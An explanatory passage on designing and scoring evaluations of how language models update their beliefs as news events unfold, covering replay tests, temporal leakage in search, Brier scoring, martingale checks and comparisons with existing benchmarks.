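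In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of its answers, using the classifier to choose them caught 63% of the outdated facts. Choosing by how often each kind of fact changes caught 49%, and choosing by the model's uncertainty about its first word caught 45%. The classifier learns from past changes, so it could also become less accurate over time, and the models tested had cutoffs no later than June 2024. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has for most commercial chatbots. The developer also controls when the chatbot searches the web, and could use the classifier to trigger a search before the model answers a doubtful question.

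## Testing whether a model does this

To test whether a model revises its beliefs when it should, a tester has to take it through an event in order and ask the same question as reports arrive. A single answer can't show this, and a good record on last month's answers doesn't show how the model will behave as the next event unfolds.

### Building the test

The events must be new to the model. Stated cutoffs are approximate, so the safest choice is an event that began after the model's release. The procedure has six steps:

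1. Choose events by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every explosion, resignation and arrest that one news agency reported in October. People tend to remember first reports that proved false, and a test built from those would reward a model that disbelieves everything.
2. Save the documents as they appear. Software copies each page with the time of the copy, and copies it again when it changes, so the test holds the noon version of a live blog as well as the evening one.
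3. Fix the moments for asking: before the first report, after each important report, after a stretch with no real news, and once the facts are settled.
4. At each moment, show the model only pages saved by then, state the date and time in the system prompt, and ask the same question in the same words.
5. Collect an ordinary answer and a probability from separate copies of the conversation. A model that has just been asked for a number may word its answer more carefully than it would for a user.
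6. Repeat each question several times. If a model's stated probability typically varies by 0.05 between runs, the difference between two single answers varies by about 0.07, which can look like a change of belief. Averaging ten runs at each moment reduces this to about 0.02.

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) built something close to such a test in *FutureSim*. Their software replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time, releasing each day's news articles to a model that can search them but cannot access the live web. The model answers 330 forecasting questions, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, and can change any forecast on any day. In its final forecasts, the best model, GPT-5.5, ranked the correct outcome first on about 25% of the questions.

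They also ran a control that other testers should copy. GPT-5.5 answered each question afresh on the day before it resolved, with no earlier forecast to revise, and its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% in the replay. The same articles were available in both versions, so the difference suggests that revising forecasts made the model less accurate than starting again. Divided attention may explain some of the gap, because the model had to handle hundreds of questions at once in the replay.

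In another run, the researchers started every model with the weakest model's forecasts. After three months, every model still scored below what it would have scored by making no forecasts, even though the software reported its poor results as questions resolved. A test that lets each model start from its own forecasts would not reveal this weakness.

### Seven conditions and their opposites

The tester has to write some of the cases, as with training examples. Each condition below is paired with one that looks similar but needs a different response.

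| Condition | Right response | Fault it exposes | Twin case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence: a named official says the explosion was deliberate | Raise the credence by the amount the report justifies | Ignoring news | An impostor website carries the same claim |
| Repetition: five outlets copy the report | No change | Counting copies as evidence | One of the five has its own witness |
| Irrelevant news: the port appoints a new director | No change | Moving whenever text arrives | The port reports that explosives were stolen last week |
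| Retraction: the only source withdraws its claim | Return to the earlier credence | Keeping the belief, or swinging to its opposite | One of two independent sources withdraws |
| Pressure without evidence: the user insists | Little or no change | Yielding | The user cites an announcement that a search confirms |
| False premise: the user asks why the navy shelled the port | Correct the premise and cite the reports | Accepting whatever a question assumes | A true premise that sounds unlikely, such as the capture of a president |
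| Settled fact: which country the port is in | A plain answer | Hedging everything | Who runs the port, which may have changed |

The tester should give credit only when a model gets both cases in a pair right. Otherwise, a model that always changes its answer, or never does, could earn half marks. In Park and colleagues' candidate-choosing task, ten models scored 69.9% overall on immediate answers after a withdrawal. That looks like moderate competence, but under paired scoring they could average at most 46.7%, their accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same.

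### Keeping the future out

A test on past events works only if, at each point in the timeline, the model has no information from later. Later information can leak in through the documents, the search tool, the model's training or the question itself.

Many testers use a search engine's date filter to retrieve only what was available at an earlier date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They set Google's filter to the day each question opened and examined about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

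The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Without any pages it scored 0.244, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from leaks. Because they chose questions with a direct leak, leaks would improve the average score less across a whole test.

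Web pages edited after their publication date can leak later information. One missile database, first published in 2017, now listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had clean text, but its sidebar linked to a story from December 2023. Checking a page's own date doesn't prevent such leaks, since one page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Testers should instead use copies saved at the time. They can check an archive by searching its text for later dates and for names that nobody knew before the event.

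**Live search can return later reports.** Goel and colleagues found a leak in Brave, another search engine. A model in a simulated 30 January 2026 searched for favourites in an Olympic ski race and got a page dated 9 January that named the medallists from 8 February. The order of results can also leak later events, because search engines rank old pages by their current relevance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results. Testers can check for leaks beforehand by searching for each outcome with the date filter on. Any result that reveals the outcome is a leak, but finding none doesn't prove that other searches are safe.

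If the model being tested needs more of the web than an archive holds, the pages have to be screened for information from after the forecast date. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use a language model for this and show it neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages, including some harmless ones whose date it couldn't establish. Hiding the answer is important because a filter that has it can remove correct predictions that a forecaster could have read at the time. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given the answer, and it removed a correct award prediction published two days before the announcement.

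A reviewer will still miss some clues. El Lahib and colleagues found a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether a war would start by 2024.

**Undeclared cutoffs.** The August 2024 version of GPT-4o normally denied knowledge of anything after October 2023. When researchers wrote in its system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing the visit in October. Testers can check for later knowledge by asking every question without documents. When Wang and colleagues did this, the best model had a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, which is consistent with ordinary background knowledge. Testers should also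 read individual answers, because a model that is correctly 99% sure of a surprising outcome has probably seen it.

**Questions that reveal their answers.** If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a model that knows it is taking a test can infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Questions written from news articles can also reveal their answers, since nobody would ask in advance whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. That example comes from Daily Oracle, where even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A tester can train a simple classifier on the questions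 alone and rewrite them if it beats guessing.

### What to score against

Yuan and colleagues score a model against the human forecast of the day because a model can score well against outcomes by luck. They are right about single events. The port explosion was an accident, so a model that output 0.10 throughout, whatever the news, would have an average Brier score of 0.010. The correct credences from the earlier example would average 0.042, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

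Over many events the objection loses most of its force. If the evidence supports a probability *p* and the model states *q*, then:

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the same for every model. The second is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the probability that the evidence supports, so with enough events, scoring models against outcomes ranks them as scoring against the true probabilities would. At noon in the port example, *p* is 0.308, and a model that stays at 0.10 scores worse than one that moves to 0.308 by 0.208² = 0.043 on average.

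The test may require many events, though. In events like this one, the model that stays at 0.10 scores better than the correct forecast whenever the explosion proves to be an accident, which happens 69% of the time. The tester needs about 80 independent events before the average difference in scores is twice the typical error from chance. Detecting an estimate that is off by only 0.05 takes about 1,400.

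Different events can also share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a set of political questions whose answers all depend on one election. A model that treats its guess about the election as certain has roughly an even chance of beating every forecaster that reports its real uncertainty, so the top-ranked model may just have made a lucky guess. Testing on several separate periods reveals this kind of luck.

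Scoring against outcomes has two more weaknesses. Recorded outcomes are sometimes wrong. A search-based system used to settle questions made errors in 1% to 5% of cases. The average Brier score also depends mostly on questions with near-even odds. Suppose half the questions have even odds and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on every even-odds question averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. The tester should report rare events separately, since they include most attacks, coups and resignations of leaders.

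Judging a model against a human crowd's forecast avoids the luck of single outcomes, and the forecast is available at once, but the crowd may be wrong. Crowd forecasts also exist only for questions that interest forecasters, so there would be none about a port in the first hour after an explosion. A model with search can find the crowd's forecast and repeat it. The crowd may also have better information. On the Nepal question, GPT-5.5's forecasts moved with the betting market but a little later, a delay that Goel and colleagues attribute to an archive without social media posts. On the American football championship, GPT-5.5 moved towards the winner before the market did, which would be scored as a mistake if the market were the standard.

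Outcomes are therefore the better standard for scoring large sets of real events, and a good crowd forecast, where one exists, is better for small sets. For constructed events, the tester chooses the likelihood ratios and can calculate the correct credence at every step. Only this calculated credence is precise enough to judge a single response to a retraction, but invented reports are tidier than real ones.

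### Checks that need no answer key

A third kind of yardstick uses only the model's own credences. By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict the direction of a model's next change from its present credence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They had a second model read a probability from the start and the end of a model's reasoning, then fitted a straight line:

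change in credence = slope × earlier credence + constant

The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model's reasoning is reinforcing what it already believed. He and colleagues found this pattern widespread across models, prompts and subjects, including event forecasting. Where outcomes were available, higher slopes went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that the slope measures a real problem.

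A companion test measures how much credences move in total. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) takes this test from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. A rational person's expected movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes in a credence *p*, equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). The ministry's statement in the earlier example was expected to lower the uncertainty from 0.213 to 0.060, a fall of 0.153. The expected squared change is 0.312 × 0.581² + 0.688 × 0.263², which is also 0.153. If a model's credences move more than its uncertainty falls, on average over many events, the model is reacting to noise.

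*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to language models and corrects for random variation between answers, which inflates the movement. Variation in the earlier credence also pushes the slope below zero, which can make a steady model seem to overreact. The tests also assume that nobody chose the events based on how they developed. In a set of only retracted stories, even a perfect reasoner's credences would fall predictably after the first report, so the tester should leave such cases out of both tests.

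### The port explosion scored

Suppose two models are tested on the port case. The first is credulous. It gives a probability of 0.60 after the noon report and 0.95 after the five copies, then barely changes it after the retraction. The second never changes its answer.

| | Correct credences | Credulous model | Model that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noon | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
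| 2 p.m. | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 4 p.m. | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Next day | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared distance from the correct credences | 0 | 0.227 | 0.019 |
| Steps in the right direction | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mean Brier score against the outcome | 0.042 | 0.417 | 0.010 |
| Movement, then fall in uncertainty | 0.097, 0.084 | 1.10, 0.04 | 0, 0 |

The model that never moves scores much better on distance from the correct credences, even though its only correct step is in the afternoon, when nothing new arrived. The credulous model scores better on directional agreement, because its only wrong step is the rise at two o'clock. A developer who relied on either measure alone would release either a chatbot that can't take in news or one that told people at four o'clock that an attack was 90% likely.

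Directional agreement gives full credit for any fall in probability after the retraction. The credulous model therefore gets full credit for falling from 0.95 to 0.90, although the evidence justified a fall from 0.31 to 0.10. It fails the test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty, because its movement is about 26 times as large. But the model that never moves passes that test perfectly.

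The faults are easiest to see in how much each report multiplied the odds:

| Report | Correct factor | Credulous model | Model that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outlet cites an unnamed official | 4 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Five outlets repeat it | 1 | 12.7 | 1 |
| The first outlet retracts | 1/4 | About 1/2 | 1 |
| Investigators find a welding fire | 1/20 | About 1/170 | 1 |

The credulous model updated almost as much on the five copies as on the original report, and then too little on the retraction. It also updated too much in response to the investigators, which happened to bring it close to the right answer. Because its final credence was 0.05, a test with one question on the second day would reveal little wrong with it. A tester should limit credences to between 0.01 and 0.99 before calculating these factors for each condition, because a credence of 0 or 1 would produce a factor of zero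 or infinity.

### Grading the wording

A model can have the right credence and still write a misleading answer. A second score should therefore cover the ordinary answers, with up to two points for each item:

| Item | Two points | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Gives the time of the newest report and of the search | Gives no time, or says "currently" |
| Attribution | Names who first made the claim and how they could know | Says "reports suggest", or counts copies as sources |
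| Strength | Readers infer a probability within 0.10 of the model's credence | Readers infer one more than 0.25 away |
| What would change the answer | Names the missing evidence or the next expected report | Says that the situation is evolving |
| Correction, if an earlier answer needs one | States the old answer, what changed and what still holds | Gives a new answer without mentioning the old one |

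The good answer for 12:15 in the earlier section gets seven points out of eight, since no correction was due. It loses a point because it mentions the lack of a second source but doesn't tell the reader what to wait for. The overhedged answer gets one point, for strength, because readers who take it to mean an even chance would be at 0.5, only 0.19 away from 0.31. The two answers had nearly the same Brier score.

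The items apply only to unsettled claims. An answer should lose points for adding a date and a caveat to a settled fact. It should fail outright if it accuses a named person without citing a named authority. The strength item needs several readers because people interpret the same phrase so differently.

### When a model does the grading

Human graders are slow and expensive, so most testers use a language model, which may mark down answers for the hedges that the test is meant to reward. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing the facts in them. Llama 3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers without the hedges, but only 47.8% with them. The larger Llama 3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human graders judged the same kind of answers by their content.

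Those graders are now old, and the larger ones were already less biased, but the experiment is easy to repeat with a current grader. The tester takes answers with known grades, adds or removes a hedge, and counts how often this changes the verdict on the facts, when it should change only the score for strength.

The grader should have the documents that were available at the time of the answer and nothing later, or it will mark a reasonable "probably an accident" as wrong when the event turns out to be an attack. It also needs the date, since a grader whose training ended before the Venezuela raid might mark a true report of it as false. Hiding the tested model's name and using a grader from another developer reduce the risk of favouritism and shared mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues used graders from three developers for their free-form answers.

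People should also grade a sample, and the tester should publish how often their grades match the grading model's. In the leakage study, the model matched people exactly on 76% of 134 pages, and most of its mistakes were off by one step on the scale. That is accurate enough to estimate how common leaks are, but not to decide whether a particular answer accused someone unfairly.

### What existing tests leave out

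Two older tests established the idea of asking models about current facts. RealTime QA (2023) published about ten new questions at a time from quizzes on news websites. FreshQA (2024) has 600 fixed questions, some with answers that change. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found in *LiveNewsBench* that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 74.3% of FreshQA without searching, and 46.8% even of its fast-changing questions. A high FreshQA score is therefore now weak evidence that a model looks for news.

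LiveNewsBench replaces its questions every quarter, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 20.5% of them correctly without search. Some of those correct answers were good guesses. For example, several models worked out that the CIA was the likely answer to a question about a covert strike on a Venezuelan dock. But Zhang and colleagues exclude any question whose answer may change, so the test covers recent events only after they have stopped unfolding. They are working on a version that includes questions with changing answers.

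Live forecasting sets such as ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX contain questions about events that haven't happened yet. The outcomes can't leak, but the tester may wait months for a result, and models tested at different times answer different questions. The replay by Wang and colleagues avoids the wait with 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. In that test, models sometimes gave more weight to unofficial reports than to newer official statements, a fault that matters for breaking news. But each model forecasts a question on only one date, so the test can't show whether it would have corrected its forecast the next day.

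*BeliefShift* (2026) follows beliefs over several conversations and separates changes caused by evidence from those caused by the model's own bias. But it tracks what users believe, so it can't show whether a chatbot keeps up with the news.

The nearest test of wording is OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 short conversations to check 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. Each conversation has a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. Scores ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

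The grading is more careful than in most tests. For every conversation, people labelled sample replies as compliant or not, and the researchers checked that the grader, using the note, agreed with those labels. But with fewer than three conversations per clause, the result for any one rule about uncertainty is very rough, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge for the collection as a whole. The conversations also cover everyday situations and leave out trick questions. No event develops while the model answers, so it could pass every conversation and still keep repeating a retracted story.

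| Test | Asks again as news arrives | Scores a probability | Scores wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | No | No | No |
| FreshQA | Only as its fixed questions get new answers | No | No |
| LiveNewsBench | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues' replay | No | Yes | No |
| FutureSim | Yes, daily | Yes | No |
| EvolveCast | Yes, before and after a news item | Yes | No |
| Model Spec Evals | No | No | Yes |

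None of these tests is designed to include retractions, and none scores both the model's credence and the sentence a reader sees. A tester could fill most of this gap by replaying events as FutureSim does, adding the constructed cases, and grading the model's ordinary answers with notes checked the way OpenAI checks its own.
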